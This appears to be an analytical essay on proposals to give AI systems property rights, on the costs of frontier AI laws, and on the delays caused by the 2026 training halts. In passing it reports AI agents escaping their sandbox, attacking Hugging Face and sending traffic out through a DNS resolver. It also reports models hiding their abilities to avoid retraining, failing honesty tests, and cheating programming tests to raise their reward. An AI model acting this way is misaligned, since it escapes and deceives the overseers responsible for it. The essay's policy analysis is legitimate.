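The third mechanism is allocation. OpenAI is unlikely to let its best model work as a researcher at Anthropic, even if the work would be worth more there. Because the model earns no wage, it also has no direct price signal showing where its work is most valuable, so a model capable of major scientific discoveries could end up answering customer complaints. The last mechanism is accountability. A system that can't make a binding promise or pay damages is risky to trade with, and the law can influence its behaviour only through a human responsible for it.

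Goldstein and Salib think owners could not get the same results by monitoring and punishing AI systems. They expect surveillance and punishment to be harder and more expensive with AGIs than with humans, and they doubt that AI companies' interests would match the public's. No overseer could gather all the scattered information that prices carry. It is also hard to make proportionate or credible threats against a system that already expects to be deleted.

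Goldstein and Salib's historical evidence varies in quality. East German energy workers were less than half as productive as West German ones, and the 3 per cent of Soviet farmland that stayed private produced roughly half of the country's food. Both comparisons mix the effects of unfree labour with those of central planning, and East Germans at least received wages. The abolition of serfdom in Russia is better evidence. Goldstein and Salib report that it raised industrial output by 39 to 86 per cent and total GDP by nearly 18 per cent.

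### What happened when Russia freed its serfs

The Russian figures come from *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2017), which compares the provinces of European Russia before and after the government freed the serfs in 1861. Serfs made up 0.1 per cent of the rural population in Arkhangelsk but 83 per cent in Mogilev. If serfdom had held the economy back, provinces with many serfs should have improved more after 1861 than provinces with few. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences.

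Comparing provinces with more and fewer serfs would be misleading if the serf-heavy ones were already on a different path, so Markevich and Zhuravskaya allowed for each province's own trend. They also used Catherine the Great's nationalisation of church estates about a century earlier, which had changed the number of serfs for unrelated reasons.

In an average province, the abolition of serfdom raised the grain harvested per unit of seed by 16.5 per cent, about as much as Russia otherwise gained in 39 years. Industrial output rose by 48 per cent, within Goldstein and Salib's range. Army recruits from private estates born after emancipation were 1.35 centimetres taller than those born before, a sign of better childhood nutrition. In the published version, Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018) call the result a "significant but partial catch up" with provinces that had relied on free labour.

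The likely cause is the ratchet effect. A landlord who saw a good harvest could demand more the next year, so serfs had reason not to produce one. Emancipation fixed the payments, and farm productivity rose only in provinces where landlords had previously been unable to commit to fixed payments. A later reform transferred land to village communes, many of which periodically redistributed it among households. The reform cancelled nearly half the gain in farm productivity, presumably because a family has little reason to improve a field that may soon go to a neighbour.

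Evidence from the American South is less favourable to the growth argument. Markevich and Zhuravskaya recount that output per person there fell sharply after the abolition of slavery, partly because people worked fewer hours. The fall in output doesn't justify slavery, since the freed people gained those hours for themselves. But an AGI that owned its time might also spend less of it on work that humans want.

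### How far does a model resemble a serf?

Developers can monitor AI systems more closely than landlords could monitor serfs. A developer can record everything a model does, give the same task to a thousand copies and compare the results. That leaves little room for shirking on tasks such as programming, where software can often check the answer. In open-ended research, it may take months to learn whether an idea is good, so the developer is in nearly the same position as a landlord who could not see how hard a serf worked.

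The ratchet effect could also have a counterpart among AI systems. If developers retrain any model that shows an unwanted ability, a model that expects this has reason to hide the ability. The Windfall Trust's article claims that current systems already conceal what they can do and adapt their outputs to their goals. Such behaviour shows that models can shirk, but not that they shirk often enough to noticeably reduce economic output, as the comparison with serfdom requires.

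A bigger difference between serfs and AI systems is that developers shape a model's goals through training, whereas landlords could not choose what serfs wanted. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, uses this difference to argue that rights would protect people against failed training at little expense. If training succeeds, AI systems that share human goals can donate their income to people, so letting them own their labour costs people almost nothing. If it fails, rights give the systems a lawful way to pursue other goals. Even a system whose only goal was to make paperclips would do better to buy them than to steal them and risk deactivation.

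Steven Byrnes replied in a comment on the essay that if developers can train AI systems not to want to steal or start pandemics, they can just as well train them not to want property. This is a serious problem for the growth argument, because a model that doesn't want income won't work harder to get it. Property rights would therefore raise effort mainly in systems whose training had failed, and that failure would raise bigger concerns than low productivity.

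Barnett's idea that AI systems could donate to the companies that trained them doesn't solve the investment problem either. A bank won't lend a company 5 billion dollars if repayment depends on a model choosing to donate.

The Russian results also suggest a less drastic remedy. If the gain came from fixing the serfs' payments, a developer might get much of the same gain by fixing a model's obligations while still owning the model. For example, the developer could promise the model some compute for its own use after it finishes its assigned work. Salib and Goldstein could answer that a promise means little if the model can't enforce it, and few Russian landlords managed to make such a commitment. But the right to enforce one promise is much narrower than the right to own all of one's labour.

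### Would higher output mean faster AI development?

Property and contract rights for AI systems could raise a country's output by letting existing models move to better jobs, while slowing progress on new models because nobody would want to finance them. Of Goldstein and Salib's four mechanisms, innovation affects frontier development most directly, but it could either speed it up or slow it down. AI systems that do research might spread good methods quickly if they were free to change employers. But an AGI with savings and long-term goals might refuse to help build a successor that would compete with it for work. Any compute it bought for its own use would also be unavailable for training, at least until chipmakers expanded production.

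Higher productivity could offset the developer's loss. In the earlier example, a developer with a 15 per cent share breaks even if the model earns 33.3 billion dollars instead of 20 billion, so freedom would have to make the model two-thirds more productive. Only the upper part of the Russian range for industrial output is that high. A gain of 18 per cent, the estimate for GDP, would raise the developer's receipts from 3 billion to about 3.5 billion, well short of the 5 billion it spent. Even if the Russian estimates applied to AI, a 15 per cent share would stop many projects that developers would pursue today.

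### How long would humans wait to benefit?

Goldstein and Salib accept that rights would transfer resources to AI systems, but argue that faster growth would eventually make up for it. In their example, if AI systems consumed half of all output, humans would break even once the economy was twice as large as it would have been without the rights.

Suppose, for illustration, that output grows by 7 per cent a year with unfree AI labour and 10 per cent with free labour, but that human consumption starts half as high with free labour. Yearly human consumption is equal in the two cases after *t* years, when 0.5 × 1.10^*t* = 1.07^*t*, which gives *t* = ln 2 ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.07), or about 25 years. Making up for the consumption lost in the meantime takes until about year 35, even if people value later consumption as much as earlier consumption.

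The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Humans catch up after eight years if AI systems consume only a fifth of output, but take about 75 years if free labour raises growth to 8 per cent instead of 10.

The evidence from Russia gives little support for a lasting growth advantage of three percentage points. Catch-up growth is a one-off gain. If output rises once by 18 per cent and AI systems take half of the total, humans keep 59 per cent of what they had before and never return to their earlier level. They come out ahead only if AI systems consume less than about 15 per cent. In Markevich and Zhuravskaya's most optimistic calculation, Russia would have been about 50 per cent richer by 1913 if it had freed its serfs in 1820. Spread over the 41 extra years of freedom, that is about 1 per cent a year, close to the 75-year case.

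The serfs were human, so their higher consumption was part of the benefit to people. Whether an AGI's consumption should count too depends on its moral status, which Goldstein and Salib leave aside in their economic argument. They suggest taxing large fortunes, whether humans or AI systems hold them. A tax would shorten the wait but also take away some of the income that was supposed to make AI systems work harder.

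### Delaware's AI-run company

Delaware may make a much more limited change first. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create a type of company called the Artificial Intelligence Company. An AI agent would manage the company, which could sign contracts, own property and sue in its own name. The bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027, according to the law firm Fasken's *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The “AI Corporation”* (2026).

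The agent would own nothing. Each AIC would have a single member, a person or a Delaware business, who supplies the capital and has a right to the profits. The member could dissolve the company or change the agent's training at any time, as long as the company's operating agreement still described the agent correctly. Developers could still charge for the use of their models, so the bill would not discourage them from training new ones.

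For the same reason, the AIC would provide little of what Goldstein and Salib want. An agent that keeps no income has no new reason to work harder, invent things or look for a better job. The bill does address accountability by giving an injured customer a company to sue, but the damages would come out of the member's capital. According to Fasken, critics object that an AI manager has no job, reputation or freedom to lose.

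The AIC could speed up deployment by removing legal obstacles. Government Technology reported that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said an AI agent probably could not start a limited liability company today because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. The draft would also protect members from an AIC's debts if they kept it adequately capitalised, did not use it for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, and did not let it do business they knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that this protection is the incentive to take part. Businesses that hesitate to let an agent act alone for fear of paying for its mistakes could limit their loss to the money they put in.

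Participants could also ask for exemptions from state regulations and licensing requirements. A committee would normally have to decide on an application within 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. That is fast for a licensing process, but a business would need a separate application for each innovation, and the agent would have to document its actions. The programme would exclude banking and end after 30 months.

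Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that autonomous commerce will move offshore if the United States doesn't provide a legal structure for it. John Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework, and Delaware gets about a third of its revenue from taxes and fees on companies, so both have a stake in the idea. Critics doubt that businesses want an AI-only company, and Spotlight Delaware could not immediately establish whether any large company had asked for one.

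If AICs became popular, they would buy more computing power and model access, and developers could spend some of the extra revenue on training. But that revenue would not matter to a developer planning a $5 billion training run unless the pilot, in which a committee reviews applications one at a time, became far larger.

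## How much time and money do existing AI laws cost frontier developers?

No law gives AI systems rights, but several already put duties on the companies that train them. Most of these requirements cost little money. A developer has to write down how it manages risks, publish a report when it releases a model, and tell officials about serious incidents. Of the laws discussed here, only China's makes a company wait for officials before it launches, and it doesn't restrict training. Any real delay would come from the weeks that scarce specialists spend on compliance, which are harder to estimate than the money.

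### The American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than 500 million dollars in yearly revenue. According to the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. The companies must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days.

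The developer must publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments before or when it releases a model. A system card, the document that developers usually publish about a new model's tests and limits, counts if it contains the same information. After release, the developer must report any critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. None of these documents needs approval, so a developer can launch a model the same day it finishes the transparency report.

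The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. Their new work is mainly regular reporting and legal checks to ensure that what they publish doesn't violate the law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*, a legal overview from November 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the act resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

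Illinois's SB 315 adds the most work. From 2028, large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year, though not for each new model. Neither California nor New York requires this. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel for employees, with monthly updates to the person who raised a concern and quarterly summaries for directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

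California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no company has to undergo an audit to develop or deploy AI. The law requires a state agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", which assess AI risks. A developer may still want such an audit, because a court can consider it as evidence if somebody sues over harm. A list of recognised auditors might also help Illinois developers, but California's criteria may not be published until the first Illinois audits begin.

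The three states' requirements overlap so much that complying with all three costs less than the sum of complying with each separately. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that each law applies to any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the company is based. OpenAI responded with a single governance framework designed to satisfy all three.

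These laws are light partly because stricter bills failed. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Legislators also removed mandatory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before they became law. CSIS finds that the bills that passed were modest and mirrored what companies already did. The low cost of current laws is therefore weak evidence of what a strict one would cost.

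People disagree about whether such light duties are enough. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the three state laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The lack of such a requirement also keeps compliance costs low, because a developer can choose a standard it already meets.

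### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act covers more models. Since August 2025, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

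The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The notice can therefore be due before training ends, but the provider may continue training while officials read it. CSIS notes that the Commission can also designate smaller models, and that the European rules cover broader harms, such as large-scale manipulation. Covering these harms makes the European risk assessment longer than an American one.

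The act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, mainly affect how quickly businesses adopt AI, not how quickly developers train it. Observer's *Why Clarity, Not Control, Will Define the Global Race to Govern A.I* (2026) reports that the EU postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027.

China's rules come closest to requiring approval before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. An accompanying 2024 technical standard called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample. Much of this testing concerns political content,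 so it can delay a chatbot's release without requiring anyone to check whether the underlying model is dangerous.

China's generative AI measures have little effect on training, as Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot shows. Baidu opened it to invited users in March 2023 and to the general public on 31 August, about two weeks after the measures took effect. Baidu could keep improving the model during those five months because the measures exempt research and development that does not serve the public. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, so the registration requirement was not a ban, but the total does not show how long each applicant waited.

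| Law | Who must comply | What must be ready by release | Must release wait for consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency report; large developers also need a published framework | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations | Safety framework and transparency report | No |
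| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations | Safety framework and transparency report; yearly audit from 2028 | No |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want state recognition | Nothing | No |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary; risk assessment for the largest models | No |
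| China's Interim Measures | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | Security assessment and registration | Yes, in practice |

The American thresholds will cover more models as training runs grow. Mondaq cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in mid-2026. SB 53 allows for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027.

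### What companies promised the White House

The federal government has no comparable statute and relies on two voluntary arrangements. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed one of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities"), on 29 September 2026.

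The companies that signed the "Super Intelligence" safety accord promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the document creates no new regulatory requirements. None of the four promises requires a company to delay a release until its auditor has finished.

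*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might still punish a company for breaking a public promise. But in another article, Cato complains that nobody has named the agency that will judge compliance or said at what point a company has failed. Careful lawyers might respond to that vagueness by demanding more documentation than a clear rule would require.

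The other arrangement is a framework for testing new models before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets a developer give federal evaluators access to a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the 30 days are a maximum and the government gets no veto. Federal tests could run at the same time as the company's own. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, so outsiders could not check what participants had to do.

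Government testing was not new to the companies. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 model assessments, some on unreleased systems. Five major developers had agreed to take part.

Even if developers held back every model for the full 30 days, users would face a one-off delay of a month, equivalent to about 1.2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Developers could train each model's successor in the meantime.

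However, a developer may not feel free to decline the voluntary 30-day test. In June, the government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's newest models. Cato Institute reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, said the government would probably do so again to a company that did not "cooperate". The test is less disruptive than a suspension of unknown length, so most developers will presumably accept it.

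### What the work costs in money

The best-known estimates of the AI Act's costs concern high-risk uses, not frontier models. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission put the cost of compliance at 6,000 to 7,000 euros for an average high-risk system worth about 170,000 euros, or roughly 4 per cent of the system's value. Checking that the system complied would add another 3,000 to 7,500 euros. Consultants produced these figures by estimating the work each duty would involve.

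The same year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act, published a much higher estimate. It predicted that the act would cost the European economy 31 billion euros over five years and reduce AI investment by almost a fifth. The forecast relied on the consultants' estimate that compliance could add 17 per cent to a system's cost. Some of the consultants replied that this figure applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small minority, and only to companies that had done none of the required work before.

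The consultants' objection seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic, but neither side's figure can settle the question for frontier developers.

 Both estimates predate the duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added to the act later.

As a rough estimate, if a developer employs 50 people full-time on compliance and each costs 500,000 dollars a year, including overheads, the total is 25 million dollars a year. For a company with 40 billion dollars in annual revenue, that is about 0.06 per cent of revenue, and 200 people would cost 0.25 per cent. For a company just above California's 500-million-dollar revenue threshold, 50 people would cost about 5 per cent of revenue, though a company of that size would probably manage with fewer.

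Penalties differ far more between California and the EU than paperwork does. California can fine a developer up to 1 million dollars per violation, which is about 13 minutes of revenue for a company that makes 40 billion dollars a year. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, which for the same company is 1.2 billion dollars, or 11 days of revenue. A developer unsure whether its documentation is good enough therefore has much more reason to hold back a release in Europe than in California.

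### Why weeks may matter more than dollars

Compliance spending is a poor measure of the burden on a developer that can't hire enough qualified staff. Few people can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it hides its abilities from evaluators. The developer may need the same people to work on its next model.

Suppose a company has one team that checks every model before release and spends six weeks on each. With six releases a year, the team is busy for 36 weeks. If a new law adds a week per model, the total rises to 42 weeks and no release has to be delayed. But with eight releases a year, the same law raises the work from 48 weeks to 56, more than a year contains. The company must then enlarge the team, simplify its tests or cut its releases to about 7.4 a year, which is roughly one fewer every two years.

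Delaying a release also costs developers sales. If a new model would raise a developer's annual revenue of $40 billion by 10 per cent, each week of delay costs about $77 million, three times the yearly cost of the 50 compliance staff.

Compliance probably affects research less than it affects release dates. If a developer permanently moved 20 of its 1,000 researchers to compliance, and progress fell in proportion, it would progress 2 per cent more slowly, or 0.28 points a year on the Epoch index. The slowdown would likely be smaller, because research also depends on compute. Paperwork uses no compute, and extra evaluations usually use very little compared with a large training run.

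### AI products that reached Europe late

Several well-known AI products came to Europe months after they appeared elsewhere, and people often cite them as evidence against the AI Act. The companies and regulators involved mostly pointed to other laws:

- **Google's Bard.** Google postponed the chatbot's European launch in June 2023 after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not received enough information about privacy. Bard arrived in July, about two months after its wide release elsewhere.
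- **Meta AI.** Meta launched its assistant in the United States in September 2023 but in Europe only in March 2025. It had paused its European plans in June 2024, when the Irish regulator asked it to delay training on users' public posts.
- **Apple Intelligence.** Apple said in June 2024 that it would withhold these features because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products. European iPhone users got them in spring 2025, about five months after Americans.

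The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models could not have required any of these delays, since those duties began to apply only in August 2025. A company might have held a product back in anticipation of them, but it would be odd to then launch it before they started. The reason for Meta's decision in July 2024 to withhold an upcoming multimodal model, one that handles images as well as text, is less clear. Meta blamed Europe's "unpredictable" regulatory environment, which could refer to several laws, although press reports at the time traced the dispute to data protection.

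All of these cases concern release in one region. Google, Meta and Apple kept developing their models for the rest of the world while European users waited. Lost European sales could reduce a developer's training budget, but a delay of two to eighteen months in one market would have to cost a lot of money before it changed a global training plan.

### Can anyone measure the effect on training?

None of the cost estimates above isolates the effect of an AI law on frontier training, and neither do surveys. In 2022 the German initiative appliedAI asked 113 European AI start-ups about the planned AI Act. Half expected it to slow innovation in Europe, and 16 per cent were considering giving up AI development or moving away. The companies were reporting their fears about a draft, and most of them did not train frontier models.

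A study of SB 53 would have almost no comparison group, because every major developer wants customers in California. Researchers could look for an unusual cluster of models trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations, which would suggest that developers were avoiding the law. Economists use the same method to find people who keep their income just below a tax threshold. But developers often keep their training compute secret, and a company competing for the best model is unlikely to give up performance to avoid a report. SB 53 has also been in force for less than a year, and the Illinois audits have not begun.

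OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and called it one of the country's strongest frontier safety laws, according to Mondaq. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't expect the law's annual audit to delay its releases by months. Its support is imperfect evidence, because a company may also back a mild law to prevent a harsher one or to make life harder for smaller competitors. Still, OpenAI is better placed than any outside analyst to judge how the audit would affect its release schedule.

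## How much did the halts of 2026 delay frontier models?

The halts of 2026 probably delayed OpenAI's later models by a few weeks, and the frontier as a whole by less. A halt is a temporary stop to training, testing or release, and developers went through at least six that year, some of them narrow. Because these halts interrupted real training runs and launches, they are the closest thing to direct evidence of how much a legally required halt would delay development. But they were all short, and no government ordered any of the halts to training.

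### Government restrictions on finished models

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive told officials. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

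The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone instead of sorting its customers by nationality, but its other models stayed available. On 26 June the department let selected trusted companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. By 1 July it had lifted the controls without explaining them, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). Most customers lost access for about 18 days.

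The order delayed the use of two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training their successors. Any harm to research probably came from the rule on employees, which kept foreign staff from using the company's best models in their work for two weeks. They could still use Claude Opus 4.8, a very good research tool that was only somewhat worse than those models.

The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) says that both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiations. OpenAI's researchers could presumably still use the model, so the limit probably hardly slowed training.

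An unannounced order can be worse for customers than a planned review of the same length. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software lost the model overnight. The Cato Institute objects that the government can issue such an order without published criteria and that companies cannot appeal it, which makes the next order hard to plan for.

### Voluntary stops in July and August

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing had escaped their closed environment and were attacking Hugging Face, another AI company. It immediately stopped running its frontier models in any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each job before letting it resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned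 to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run for longer, until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives that date but not when the hold began. The company called the run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" the run, so it is unclear whether training had already begun in July. The hold delayed the run by 39 days if it was under way or ready to start on 20 July, but by less than two weeks if OpenAI had scheduled it for the middle of August.

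Separately, OpenAI concluded on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. It required stricter security for all work on Astra, and many jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to safer systems. GPT-6 Astra still came out on 3 September. OpenAI says it delayed parts of the model's development and release, but it gives no original release date. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so any time lost on it would delay those models, not GPT-6 Astra.

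OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not quantify the delays, and it had a reason to emphasize its sacrifices because it had just lost control of its agents. Still, Forkast reported that OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

Anthropic halted less of its work. After disclosing that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, it stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. These environments are sets of tasks on which a model practises, and a developer can usually train on other tasks while engineers repair the risky ones. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that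 its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac, so the suspension evidently did not delay that launch for long.

### The September pause and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's new security measures failed within weeks. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and stopped using them internally.

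OpenAI resumed both activities on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this only on 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could easily have thought the pause was still going on. The dates come from OpenAI, and outsiders can't check them from its product releases, because it released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, all during the pause.

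OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

The cancelled launch is the only case with a planned date to compare against, and only the month is known. Users waited between 17 and 47 days, depending on whether OpenAI had planned the launch for 31 October or 1 October. But the cancellation may not have delayed progress. If OpenAI would have released GPT-6.2 Astra in November anyway, users missed a few weeks with an intermediate version, and the best model available at the end of November was the same. If engineers had to spend October repairing faults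 that GPT-6.2 Astra would have inherited, that model was delayed too.

### How large was the delay?

At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress comes to about 0.04 points a day. The table shows how many points would have been lost to each halt if all progress had stopped for its full length and nobody had made up any of it afterwards.

| Halt | Who decided | What stopped | Length | Cost if all progress had stopped |
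|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Customers' access | About 18 days | 0.7 points |
| OpenAI's summer training pause | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 14 days | 0.5 points |
| Hold on OpenAI's largest run | OpenAI | One very large training run | At most 39 days | 1.5 points |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | 0.4 points |
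| Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | One release | 17 to 47 days | 0.7 to 1.8 points |

Adding up the whole column would overstate the delay to training. The export controls and the cancelled launch kept models from users rather than slowing training, and the two-week training pause probably overlapped with the hold on the largest run. The worst case for training at OpenAI is therefore 39 days plus 11, or 50 days and 1.9 points, unless the lost work also slowed later projects.

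The true figure is probably well below that, because much of OpenAI's research continued. If the remaining work produced half the usual progress, the loss falls to 25 days, or about 1 point. The one-half is a guess, and even OpenAI may not know the real share. The effect on the frontier was smaller still, because the index tracks the best model from any developer. A halt at one company lowers the top score only if that company would otherwise have set the next record.

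None of this is visible in the trend. The top score moves in jumps, and re-estimating the index can move a model's score by up to a point even if the model hasn't changed. A halt would have to stop all progress everywhere for 52 days to leave a gap of 2 points, twice the largest shift from re-estimation. The export controls could not have left any gap, because the top score doesn't fall when a company withdraws a released model.

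The trend would look the same whether OpenAI had lost no time or a month, so its smoothness doesn't show that the halts caused no delay. It is even weaker evidence about the effect of a long halt. A six-month stop at every developer would leave the index 7 points lower, a drop too large to mistake for noise.

The figures for training also come entirely from voluntary halts, which probably delay models less than ordered halts of the same length. OpenAI chose which jobs to stop, restarted the most useful ones as soon as it thought they were safe, and decided when it had done enough. An authority might make every job wait for the slowest one.

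### Did OpenAI make up the lost time?

OpenAI had a strong financial reason to keep its chips in use. It trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of them, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At an illustrative 3 dollars per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle would cost 7.2 million dollars a day, or about 79 million over the 11-day September pause.

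Some of this capacity went to safety. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the slowdown had moved significant computing power and many researchers to alignment and monitoring, The Deep View reported. In September, OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power to run agents that tried to break out of its research systems, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. Work like this makes the next training run safer but does little to make the model more capable, so most of the computing power used for it did not make up for lost progress.

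Some of the safety work probably helped development. OpenAI improved the scoring in reinforcement learning so that it catches models that cheat. A model that gets a high score for tricking a programming test learns to trick tests instead of learning to program. The company also ran smaller experiments before it restarted its largest run, and catching a mistake in a small run wastes far less computing than catching it in a huge one. If the five-week wait prevented one failed run, OpenAI may have recovered much of the delay.

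During the September pause, OpenAI stopped training and also stopped using its frontier models internally, so researchers who relied on them to write code or analyse results had to work with weaker ones. The models OpenAI released during the pause are poor evidence that it made up the lost time, because it must have done most of the work on them before the pause began.

Catching up would be much harder after a long halt. For two weeks, researchers can analyse old results, repair their tools and plan the next run. After six months, they would have finished most of the work that doesn't need a frontier model, and some would have left for companies that were still training. Each extra week would therefore probably add more delay than the one before, so multiplying the delay from OpenAI's 11-day halt by 16 would understate the delay from a six-month halt.

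### The safeguards that stayed

The restrictions that OpenAI kept after the halts could cause more delay than the halts themselves. It now monitors training and testing in which its stronger models use tools, and estimates that this takes about 20 per cent of the computing power it monitors, though the share varies a lot between jobs.

If half of a developer's research computing needs such monitoring, the same research takes 10 per cent more computing power (0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.1). A developer whose computing power doubles every year would then reach any given level of useful computing about 50 days later (log₂ 1.1 = 0.14 years), which equals the worst-case total for OpenAI's training halts. If its computing power quadruples every year, the delay is 25 days.

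These growth rates and the share of monitored work are assumptions. The delay to new models would probably be shorter, because computing power is only one input to research. In this calculation, monitoring that takes up a fixed percentage of exponentially growing computing power causes a one-off delay, which doesn't grow unless that percentage rises.

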